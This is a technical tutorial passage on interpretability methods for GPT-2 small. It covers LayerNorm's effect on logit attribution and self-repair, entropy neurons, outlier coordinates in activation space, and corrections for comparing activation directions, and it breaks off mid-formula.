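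$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{d\cdot c}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{d\cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{d\cdot (r-c)}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

Direct logit attribution (DLA) freezes LayerNorm by dividing every component's contribution by the LayerNorm scale from the original forward pass. The direct effect (DE) of component $c$ is how far the score falls when $c$ is removed from the final residual stream and the scale is recomputed for what remains. Neither quantity includes changes in later heads or MLPs.

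These definitions follow *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, but other papers use the terms differently. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "direct effect" for the frozen quantity. Stolfo and colleagues also hold the divisor fixed for the direct effect, and they call the recomputed version the total effect. An analyst comparing published numbers has to check the formula behind them.

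Suppose the final residual is $r = (3, -3, 1, -1)$, the component is $c = (2, -2, 0, 0)$ and the readout is $d = (1, -1, 0, 0)$. The residual has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/4} \approx 2.24$, so the score is $r \cdot d / 2.24 = 6/2.24 \approx 2.68$. The frozen attribution uses the same standard deviation and is $c \cdot d / 2.24 = 4/2.24 \approx 1.79$, two thirds of the score.

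Removing the component leaves $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which has a standard deviation of 1. The new score is $2/1 = 2$, so the direct effect is only 0.68. The removal reduces the dot product from 6 to 2, but it also reduces the divisor from 2.24 to 1, which more than doubles the contribution of what is left.

Splitting the rest of the residual into two further components gives a fuller picture.

| Component | Frozen attribution | Direct effect |
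|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 0, 0) | 1.79 | 0.68 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | −0.15 |

The frozen attributions add up to the score of 2.68, while the direct effects add up to only about 0.7. The last component is perpendicular to the readout, so its frozen attribution is zero. It still lowers the score because it makes the residual longer, which increases the divisor.

Rearranging the two definitions shows exactly where they part:

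$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{DLA}(c) - \Big(\frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r-c)} - 1\Big)\big(L - \mathrm{DLA}(c)\big)$$

The last bracket is what all the other components contribute to the score. Removing $c$ rescales that contribution by the ratio of the old divisor to the new one. For the first component in the table, the ratio is 2.24 and the others contribute 0.89, so the correction is $1.24 \times 0.89 \approx 1.11$, which is the gap between 1.79 and 0.68.

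Real heads change the divisor far less than this. If both vectors have a mean of zero, and $c$ has $\alpha$ times the length of $r$ and a cosine similarity of $\cos\theta$ with it, then

$$\frac{\sigma(r-c)}{\sigma(r)} = \sqrt{1 - 2\alpha\cos\theta + \alpha^2}$$

Removing a component a tenth as long as the residual lowers the divisor by only 0.5% if the component is perpendicular to everything else in the residual, but by 4.6% if its cosine similarity to the residual is 0.5. Alignment therefore matters more than length for most heads, and components that all push towards the same answer tend to be aligned.

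### How far the two measures differ in GPT-2 small

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large public text collection. The readout was the logit of the correct next token. To summarise the disagreement, the paper uses the average absolute gap as a percentage of the average absolute direct effect:

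$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{mean of } |\mathrm{DLA} - \mathrm{DE}|}{\text{mean of } |\mathrm{DE}|} \times 100\%$$

| Model | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The error is zero because both formulas reduce to $d\cdot c$ over the divisor when the divisor is a fixed number, so this row only confirms that the code was right. The fine-tuned control shows that extra training alone doesn't bring the measures closer together. Its error is higher than the original model's, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

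An error of 49% means that the typical gap between the two measures is about half as large as the typical effect, but it doesn't show how well the frozen attributions rank the heads. If every frozen attribution were exactly 1.49 times the direct effect, the error would be 49% and the ranking would be perfect. If two heads had direct effects of 1.0 and 0.9 and frozen attributions of 0.95 and 1.0, the error would be only 8%, but the heads would swap places. The paper reports no consistent proportional relationship between the two measures across samples, so a constant correction factor wouldn't fix the frozen values. It doesn't report a rank correlation or how many heads are among the strongest by both measures.

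The formula for the gap suggests that frozen attributions are more reliable for strong heads than for weak ones. Suppose removing a head lowers the divisor by about 1%, so the ratio is 1.01, and the other components together contribute 10 logits. The gap is then 0.1 logits, regardless of the head's own contribution. This is 5% of the frozen attribution of a head that contributes 2 logits, but a head with a frozen attribution of 0.1 logits would have a direct effect of zero. An analyst looking for the few most important heads may therefore find nearly the same ones with either measure, but the order further down the list is unreliable.

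The choice of readout matters for the same reason. For a logit difference $D$, the gap is the fractional change in the divisor times $D - \mathrm{DLA}(c)$. On the IOI prompts, where the average difference is 3.56, a ratio of 1.01 gives a gap of about 0.026 logits for a head that contributes 1 logit, or 2.6% of its contribution. This would help explain why Wang and colleagues' plots changed little when they tried to correct for LayerNorm. The 49% figure comes from single logits, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a logit difference.

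Part of the gap between the two measures may come from a constant shared by all logits, which enlarges $L$ without affecting the probabilities. The two formulas in the paper contain no centring step, though software can centre the unembedding matrix beforehand. The test also covered only attention heads. An MLP in a late layer can write a longer vector than a single head, so removing it could change the divisor more.

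### Self-repair through the divisor

Self-repair occurs when ablating a component changes the model's output less than the component's contribution would suggest. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers also compensate for the loss of an entire attention layer. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

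Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair of single heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes in the logit of the correct token:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta L - \Delta\mathrm{DLA}$$

If a head has a frozen attribution of 0.5 and its replacement contributes about zero, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. By this definition, the four-number example has self-repair of 1.11, although it contains no other component that could respond.

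For a change that reaches only the final residual stream, with divisors $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta L = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DLA}$$

When the divisor shrinks, the first term enlarges the existing score. The second term also makes the loss slightly larger, but a head's attribution is usually small compared with the whole logit, so the first term tends to have the larger effect. If the correct token's logit is 10 above another token's, a ratio of just 1.02 adds 0.2 to the gap. For comparison, Rushing and Nanda describe attributions above 1 as already significant for a head.

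They suggest that the divisor usually shrinks because the output of a head that strongly raises the correct token's logit tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream. Removing that output therefore shortens the sum, and replacing it with unrelated output is unlikely to restore the lost length.

An experiment on Pythia-160M isolated the effect. The attention heads and the MLP in each layer of this model read the same input, so only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. The experiment ablated head 11.2 on a million tokens and examined the 2% on which its attribution was highest. Replacing the head's output with its output from unrelated text lowered the final LayerNorm's divisor on 90.66% of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's mean output lowered the divisor on 98.75%, and replacing it with zeros did so on all of them. For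 another head in the same layer, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

GPT-2 small doesn't allow such a clean test, because the layer 11 MLP takes the layer 11 heads' output as input. An analyst has to hold that MLP's output constant to attribute a change to the final divisor. The size of the effect also varies between heads in the same layer. For head 11.3, zero ablation changed the divisor more than the two other ablation methods did, while for another layer 11 head, all three methods had similar effects.

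Rushing and Nanda estimated LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at around 30% of a head's frozen attribution, averaged over many layers, across GPT-2 small, medium and large and Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They also found self-repair in Llama-7B but did not include that model in their LayerNorm estimates. The LayerNorm mechanism doesn't depend on subtracting the mean, so it also applies to RMSNorm, which Llama models use.

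That 30% is a rough figure. It covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest attribution. Rushing and Nanda limited the share on each token to between 0% and 100% before averaging, because the raw shares were too extreme to interpret. Their plot of the averages needed an axis running to thousands of percent. Setting negative shares to 0% raises the average, and capping shares at 100% lowers it. The paper's summary describes the figure as a share of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's attribution. If a head has an attribution of 1.0 and total self-repair of 0.6, a LayerNorm contribution of 0.3 is 30% of the attribution and 50% of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

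Later components account for the rest of the self-repair. Some neurons in the last MLP partly cancel the output of earlier heads, and stop when that output is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this pattern when they ablated head 9.11 in GPT-2 small, where a few neurons accounted for much of the repair. Freezing LayerNorm during an ablation would therefore remove only part of the self-repair.

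These errors usually matter less for circuit analysis because a few components tend to have much larger effects than the rest, and Rushing and Nanda point out that even a large fractional error leaves those at the top. A component near the cut-off can still be wrongly included or excluded, especially if self-repair varies between components. Self-repair through LayerNorm is also not evidence of redundancy. Ablating a head may have a small effect because it shortens the residual stream, which LayerNorm then rescales, even if no other component backs up the head.

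### Neurons that change confidence through the scale

GPT-2 small also uses the divisor in its normal operation. Some neurons in the last MLP have unusually large output weights but hardly affect the relative logits. Training penalises large weights, which suggests that these serve some purpose. Stolfo and colleagues showed that the neurons act through the final LayerNorm. These entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, change the entropy of the model's output, or how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary.

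To find candidates, they projected each neuron's output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ onto every row of the unembedding and calculated the variance over the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{W_U[t]\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert W_U[t]\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

Here $W_U[t]$ is the unembedding row of vocabulary entry $t$. A neuron with a low variance adds nearly the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels any amount added equally to all logits. In GPT-2 small, a few last-layer neurons have both a very low variance and a large weight norm.

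Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. A singular value decomposition splits the unembedding's input space into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly it affects the logits. In GPT-2 small, these values drop to nearly zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions form what is effectively a null space. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout during training encourages such a space. Of two Pythia-160M models that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, particularly among the smallest ten or so.

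The four-number example has a null direction, since the readout $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ gives zero weight to the last two coordinates. Adding $(0, 0, 2, -2)$ to the residual changes it to $(3, -3, 3, -3)$. The dot product with the readout is still 6, so the added vector has a frozen attribution of zero, but the standard deviation rises from 2.24 to 3 and the score falls from 2.68 to 2.

With a full vocabulary, a larger divisor shrinks all the logit differences together. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens correspond to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Doubling the divisor turns them into 2, 1 and 0, with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The most likely token is the same, but its probability is lower. In GPT-2 small, the order of close competitors could still change slightly, because the LayerNorm bias contributes constant logits that don't shrink with the rest.

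Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's influence passes through the divisor. They set one neuron's activation to its mean and recorded the absolute change in loss, first with the divisor recomputed and then with the original divisor held fixed:

$$\text{share through the scale} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean } |\Delta\text{loss}| \text{ with the divisor fixed}}{\text{mean } |\Delta\text{loss}| \text{ with the divisor recomputed}}$$

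The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text and tested six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small. Holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed made no significant difference to the random neurons' effects. For the entropy neurons, the share of the effect that went through the divisor was around 80%. This share was similar in Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. Because the formula compares averages of absolute changes, the direct effect and the effect through the divisor don't have to add up to the total, and a share can be negative when the two oppose each other.

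The LayerNorm removal paper provides independent evidence for this mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Ablating the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

Neuron 11.2378 is one of the strongest in GPT-2 small. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the mean, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. The neuron therefore works like a hedge, slightly raising the loss on correct predictions while preventing very large losses on mistakes.

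The neuron is especially active when text repeats. Given 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, GPT-2 small becomes very confident during the repetition, and capping the neuron's activation there lowered the output entropy by up to 70%. For repeated phrases in natural web text, the reduction was at most 20%. The neuron's activity comes partly from induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Forcing head 5.1 to attend only to the first token, as it usually does when inactive, cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to 4. Replacing the head's output with its average during repetition cut the activation only to about 8, so the neuron responds mostly to the repetition itself rather than to which token comes next.

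An analyst who relied on frozen attribution would discard neuron 11.2378 as irrelevant. Ablating head 5.1 could also mislead, because it removes the head's copying signal and also weakens a neuron that had been shrinking every logit difference. The analyst can separate these effects by plotting the centred logits of the whole vocabulary after the ablation against those before it. A change in the divisor scales nearly all the logits by the same factor, so their points fall on a line through the origin. A change in what the model copies moves particular tokens off that line.

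Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that affect confidence without relying on LayerNorm's divisor. These neurons, which they call token frequency neurons, raise or lower each logit according to how common the token is. They change the logits directly, so their effect still shows when LayerNorm is frozen. In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons had a considerably larger effect than token frequency neurons on how far the predictions departed from token frequencies.

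### When to freeze, recompute or patch

Interpretability researchers usually freeze the divisor, which is correct for describing how a particular score came about. During one forward pass, the divisor at a given position is a single known number, so dividing each component's contribution by it gives shares that add up to the actual score. The 49% is an error only if the analyst uses those shares to predict the effect of removing a head.

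Direct effects can mislead too, because each is measured with everything else left in place. In the four-number example, removing $(2, -2, 0, 0)$ lowers the score by 0.68 and removing $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ lowers it by 0.15, but removing both lowers it by 2.68, the sum of their frozen attributions. When several heads write the same answer, as the name movers do, measuring them one at a time can make each look unimportant. Subtracting a component's output also produces a residual stream that might never occur when the model runs on real text.

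Freezing also helps when comparing components. All components at the same position in the same prompt share a divisor, so it doesn't affect their frozen ranking for a given readout. Divisors can affect rankings averaged over prompts, because the same dot product counts for more in a prompt with a small divisor.

The better method depends on the question.

| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
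| How does the score in this forward pass divide among the components? | Freeze the final LayerNorm | misses components that act through the divisor |
| What would the score be without this output, if no later component responded? | Subtract the output and recompute the final LayerNorm | effects don't add up across components |
| How much does the behaviour depend on this component, including later responses? | Patch its output and run the rest of the model normally | mixes the component's own effect with self-repair |
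| Does the component affect confidence or the choice of answer? | Ablate it with the divisor fixed and again with it recomputed | the two parts may partly cancel |

For the third question, replacing a component's output with its output on a similar prompt usually changes the LayerNorm divisor less than replacing it with zeros, because the new output has about the same length as the original. To stay closer to the model's normal states, Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm during ablation or avoiding zero ablation. But freezing would hide an entropy neuron's effect, so it is better suited to studying which answer a component supports than how certain the model is. Attribution patching can save time when there are too many components to patch individually. Its errors appear to come mainly from parts of the model other than LayerNorm.

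It is most informative to report the frozen, recomputed and patched values together, with the same replacement output $c^*$ in each. The first two are then

$$\frac{d\cdot(c-c^*)}{\sigma(r)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d\cdot r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{d\cdot(r-c+c^*)}{\sigma(r-c+c^*)}$$

and the third is the drop in the score after a full patched run. Suppose they are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.20 for some head. The final divisor accounts for the drop from 0.50 to 0.42, and changes in later components account for the remaining 0.22. Those changes include the effect of the head on the LayerNorms inside later layers, so the final divisor's 0.08 is not LayerNorm's entire influence. If the analyst used zeros in the first calculation and another prompt's output in the patch, the gaps would also reflect the difference between the two replacements.

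A report should also state whether the readout was a single logit, a centred logit or a logit difference, and how much the divisor changed. For a claim about which heads matter most, the number of heads in the top ten by both measures is more useful than an average percentage error. Recomputing the final LayerNorm takes little effort because the saved residual stream and head outputs are enough to calculate the direct effects of all 144 heads without running the model again.

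## Comparing directions in an unevenly spread activation space

Two attention heads can raise the logit of " Mary" by the same amount while writing quite different vectors to the residual stream. Cosine similarity doesn't reliably show whether those vectors are related, because the activations of two randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2 small can have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

### Two sources of a high average cosine

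Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this effect by averaging the cosine over random pairs of words:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the activations of two words from different contexts at the same layer. The average would be 0 if activations pointed equally often in every direction and 1 if they all pointed the same way.

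A mean vector shared by all tokens raises the average cosine similarity between activations. Suppose each activation is the sum of a fixed vector of norm 10 and a deviation of norm 5. Suppose also that the deviations are perpendicular to the fixed vector and unrelated to each other. The dot product of two activations then averages $10^2 = 100$, and each activation has a squared norm of $100 + 25 = 125$, so the average cosine is $100/125 = 0.8$. Centring subtracts the mean vector from every activation, which leaves only the deviations and reduces the average cosine to 0.

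A few outlier coordinates can also make the average cosine similarity between activations high. Suppose one coordinate is 50 at every token, while the other 767 form a vector of norm 20 whose direction is unrelated across tokens. The average cosine is then $2500/(2500 + 400) \approx 0.86$, even though the activations share only one coordinate.

Centring also works here if the coordinate is exactly 50 at every token. But suppose it is 80 at half the tokens and 20 at the other half. Its mean is still 50, and centring turns its values into +30 and −30. The cosine between two tokens is now about $900/1300 \approx 0.69$ if their values have the same sign and −0.69 if the signs differ. These cosines cancel over many pairs, so the measured anisotropy is 0, although one coordinate still determines almost the whole cosine. An analyst therefore needs to know both the average cosine and which coordinates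 make the cosine vary between pairs.

### Which coordinates dominate in GPT-2 small

Ethayarajh found that the average cosine similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 after layers 1 to 7 of GPT-2, then rose steeply to almost 1 at the end. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average from other similarity scores. For example, if random words average 0.99, two occurrences of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than random words usually are, although 0.95 alone would suggest that context hardly matters. After this correction, occurrences of the same word in different sentences seemed almost no more similar than random words in GPT-2's last layer.

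Subtracting an average doesn't change which coordinates produce the score, however. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one contribution per coordinate:

$$\cos(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{768} \frac{x_k\,y_k}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia. They also removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table gives their GPT-2 results, with the top three shares summed.

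| Where in the model | Average cosine | Share from the top three coordinates | Variance explained without those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 0 | 0.484 | 16% | 99.6% |
| After layer 0 | 0.626 | 64% | 88.8% |
| After layer 5 | 0.485 | 74% | 68.4% |
| After layer 7 | 0.461 | 67% | 79.7% |
| After layer 10 | 0.640 | 81% | 35.2% |
| After layer 11 | 0.885 | 97% | 23.2% |

The input resembles the first worked example. Its cosine is already high, but no single coordinate contributes much more than 5% of it. GPT-2 small's token embeddings have a large common mean, spread mostly over the coordinates that the position vectors also use. From layer 0 onwards, the outlier coordinates dominate the cosine. By the last row, three of the 768 coordinates largely determine how token pairs rank by cosine. That row probably also reflects the final LayerNorm's learned scale and bias, since Hugging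 Face's GPT-2 code applies the final LayerNorm before it returns the last hidden state.

The first token only partly explains these high values. Pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine above 0.99 in most layers, but pairs at other positions still averaged 0.623. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey by the AI safety company Conjecture, plots the first 64 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream and finds one positive and one negative outlier, which stay at the same coordinates across layers and ordinary tokens.

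After removing the top five coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's comparison between occurrences of the same word. These were now clearly more alike than random words in every layer, so a handful of coordinates had produced the earlier conclusion that the last layer keeps little trace of a word's identity. They state that no layer of any model had an average cosine above 0.25 after the removal. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-2's input, where the average cosine was 0.484 before the removal and five coordinates can't account for much more than a quarter of it.

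### Do the outlier coordinates matter to the model?

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's output, which could justify their influence on the measure. They zeroed one coordinate at a time in the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted distribution over 10,000 tokens. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In GPT-2's last layer, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine made a negligible difference.

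They zeroed the chosen coordinate by setting LayerNorm's learned scale and bias for it to zero, which limits what the result shows. In the final LayerNorm, this removes the coordinate from the unembedding's input but leaves it in the divisor, so the test would miss an effect that works through the divisor, like that of the entropy neurons. Conjecture reports, without giving figures, that zeroing the outliers has a large effect on GPT-2's loss. The two results need not conflict, because deleting a coordinate from the residual stream itself would change the divisor in every later LayerNorm and could also disrupt the attention sink.

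Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and seven other models on five two-way classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then classified each sentence by whether the highest-variance coordinate of the sentence embedding was above or below a threshold. For GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews the gap was under a tenth of a percentage point. The method lost far more accuracy in BERT and RoBERTa.

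The small drop in accuracy understates how much worse the single coordinate does at deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. On this task, the full GPT-2 was right 78.9% of the time and the single coordinate 74.1%. Always guessing the more common answer would score 68.4%, so the coordinate keeps only about half of the full model's improvement over guessing.

Both papers can be right because they tested different things. Timkey and van Schijndel studied next-token prediction in the original model, where 50,257 logits depend on the final vector. Rudman and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to output a single yes or no. Fine-tuning could have encoded the label in a coordinate that already varied widely, and the average variance of GPT-2's top coordinate rose from 619 to 3,512. A threshold test also shows only that the label is present in the coordinate. Rudman and colleagues found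 several other coordinates that could classify nearly as well, and they didn't ablate the top one to see whether the model depended on it.

A large coordinate also has little direct effect on the probabilities if its entries in the unembedding are nearly equal across the vocabulary. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that these entries differ in many newer models, where last-layer outlier coordinates raise the logits of frequent words in every context. The other coordinates together can outweigh them when a rarer word is needed. If GPT-2 relied heavily on its outliers in this way, removing them should have shifted its predictions towards rare words, but Timkey and van Schijndel saw almost no change.

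In feature work, it is therefore unsafe to delete these coordinates as noise, because they may contain most of the signal that a probe uses on a fine-tuned GPT-2. It is equally unsafe to report a similarity score without disclosing that these coordinates determine it.

### Why single coordinates stand out

Outlier coordinates are odd because every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it through full matrices. If not for LayerNorm's mean subtraction and its learned scale and bias, rotating the whole stream and the matrices to match would leave the predictions unchanged. A strong signal should then be spread over many coordinates, in proportions that depend on the random initialisation. When a few coordinates stand out, something has favoured the coordinate axes, which researchers call a privileged basis.

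Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. They measured the effect by kurtosis, computed over the coordinates of one activation vector:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2\Big)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\mu$ their mean. Fourth powers make this number very sensitive to a few large values. A vector of normally distributed coordinates has a kurtosis of about 3, while a vector of width 768 with a single nonzero coordinate has one of about 766. Their model's activations were far above 3. After a random rotation of the same activations, the value was almost exactly 3, so the excess came from alignment with the axes.

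They then tested the possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that has a single learned scale and no mean subtraction didn't remove the outliers, which if anything grew slightly. Rounding errors were another candidate, because adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, and keeping them in separate coordinates might reduce that loss. But rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the blocks and the residual stream learned as well as the original. When all blocks shared one rotation, the outliers vanished from the residual stream but reappeared in the blocks' own coordinates. They almost disappeared everywhere when each block had its own rotation. Large outliers apparently form only if the blocks share a set of axes.

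That left Adam, the optimizer used to train the model. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. In Adam's first step, every weight moves by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

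If two weights have gradients 1 and 0.1, SGD moves them in the ratio 10 to 1, while Adam moves them equally, along (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the gradient's coordinates to about (0.78, −0.64). Adam then steps along (1, −1) in the new axes, which is (1, 0) in the old ones. Rotating the axes therefore changes the direction of Adam's step but not SGD's.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively blamed Adam for the privileged basis, because they had not trained a model without it. Caples later reported in a LessWrong post finding no privileged basis in models trained with SGD. *From Attention to Activation* made a fuller comparison using GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Most of these models used a normalisation with one learned scale for all coordinates and softmax-1, a softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator that lets a head attend to nothing. The paper also introduced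 OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam, and rotates the resulting step back.

| Training set-up | Mean kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also divides by a running average for each weight | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
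| OrthoAdam with LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, but training with OrthoAdam took the usual time and also gave a kurtosis of 3. The optimizer may not fully explain the outliers, though, because in the bottom two rows they came back without any change of optimizer.

Longer runs of the same model size, which measured the first token separately, help explain the softmax row. At tokens after the first, kurtosis was 141.5 with Adam and the ordinary softmax. Changing only the softmax left it at 144.2, while changing only the optimizer cut it to 20.2. At the first token, changing only the optimizer lowered kurtosis from 514.9 to 446.4. So the ordinary softmax seems to bring back mainly the first token's outliers, while those at other tokens depend mostly on the optimizer.

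Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers form without LayerNorm's separate scale for each coordinate if the model is trained with Adam. The OrthoAdam result shows that a model with those scales can form outliers even when the optimizer no longer favours the axes. Either the scales or an optimizer that favours the axes therefore seems to be enough to produce outliers, and neither is necessary. GPT-2 small has LayerNorm and the ordinary softmax, but nobody has retrained OpenAI's original model under other conditions, so these experiments suggest where its outliers came from but don't prove it.

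### Coordinate 138 and common words

None of this explains what the favoured coordinates encode. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked them in BERT and RoBERTa to how often a token occurs in the training text, and attributed the outliers to highly uneven word frequencies. Both an optimizer biased towards the axes and a signal strong enough to dominate one of them could contribute to the outliers.

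Coordinate 138 in GPT-2 small is a plausible example. In the token embedding table, its value is higher for common tokens than for rare ones. It varies unusually widely between tokens, and in many layers the LayerNorm before the MLP gives it an exceptionally large learned scale. This would make sense if the model stored an initial prediction there, based only on how common each token is, and its MLPs adjusted that prediction to the context.

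The evidence that coordinate 138 represents token frequency is a correlation in the weights. The length of a token's embedding and its projection onto the average embedding also track frequency, so coordinate 138 isn't the only candidate for representing it. Coordinate 138 is also one of the three coordinates that mark position 0 for the attention sink, which makes it a poor indicator of either frequency or position 0.

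If two groups of words differ in frequency, their activations will differ along coordinate 138, whatever else distinguishes them. A probe that separates medical terms from everyday words may therefore have learned little more than word frequency. Matching the groups for frequency is better than deleting the coordinate, because other coordinates also vary with frequency.

### Choosing a correction

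The table lists four common corrections. In it, $\mu$ is the mean activation at one layer, $s$ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.

| Correction | Calculation | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | $x - \mu$ | differences in variance, and correlations | the shared mean |
| Standardizing | $(x-\mu)/s$, coordinate by coordinate | correlations between coordinates | the mean and each coordinate's scale |
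| Whitening | $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$ | each activation's departures from the overall pattern | the mean, all scales and all correlations |
| Rank correlation | replace each vector's entries by their ranks, then correlate | the order of the coordinates | the size of the gaps between them |

In the worked examples, rank correlation handles the single coordinate of 50 well. That coordinate ranks first in every vector, but it is only one of 768 ranks, so the similarity falls from 0.86 to about 0.004. Rank correlation does little for a mean of norm 10 spread over many coordinates, because the mean puts the coordinates in much the same order at every token. Centring first would fix that. The coordinate that alternates between 80 and 20 still contributes ±0.69 to the cosine after centring, and standardizing reduces this to about ±0.001.

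Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the corrected similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardizing worked best overall. Centring alone gave large gains in most models but failed in GPT-2's last layer, where one to three coordinates with very high variance still dominated the cosine. Removing the top principal components after centring also failed there, no matter how many they removed. Rank correlation helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing. With standardizing, similarities from GPT-2's later layers matched the human ratings about as well as those from its middle layers, so the apparent loss of word meaning near the output was another artefact.

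This test is narrow because it averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences, which removes most of the effect of context, and because it measures agreement with human judgments. GPT-2 small doesn't standardize its own activations, and its LayerNorms apply learned scales that can give an outlier coordinate more weight, as they do for coordinate 138. A high standardized cosine shows that two activations hold similar information, but an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses that similarity.

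Whitening goes further, and in GPT-2 small it is riskier. Conjecture found that the variance of the residual stream falls off roughly as a power law across its principal components, so the last components have very little variance. Whitening enlarges them until they count as much as the first, and any error in estimating them grows by the same factor. An analyst who whitens needs far more than 768 tokens, the number of coordinates, and should usually add a small constant to every variance before inverting. The advantage of whitening is that its cosines, unlike standardized cosines and rank correlations, don't depend on the choice of axes.

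Standardizing is a sensible default for most comparisons of activations in GPT-2 small. The mean and standard deviations should be computed on varied text at the same layer, excluding position 0. It also helps to report the raw cosine and the share of it that comes from the top three coordinates. If the raw and standardized values agree, the outliers weren't responsible for the result.

Directions from the weights need different treatment because they have no mean to subtract. A steering vector or an SAE output direction $d$ is added to an activation, so in standardized coordinates it becomes $d/s$. A probe $w$ takes a dot product with the activation, so it must become $s \odot w$ to give the same answer on standardized activations. Dividing the probe by $s$ would shrink the coordinates that should be enlarged.

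### Random directions with the right covariance

Even after a correction, an analyst has to decide how large a cosine is surprising. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. By that standard, 0.15 is more than four standard deviations out. But the figure assumes isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere. For centred vectors with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{768}$ along their principal components, the standard deviation is roughly

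$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

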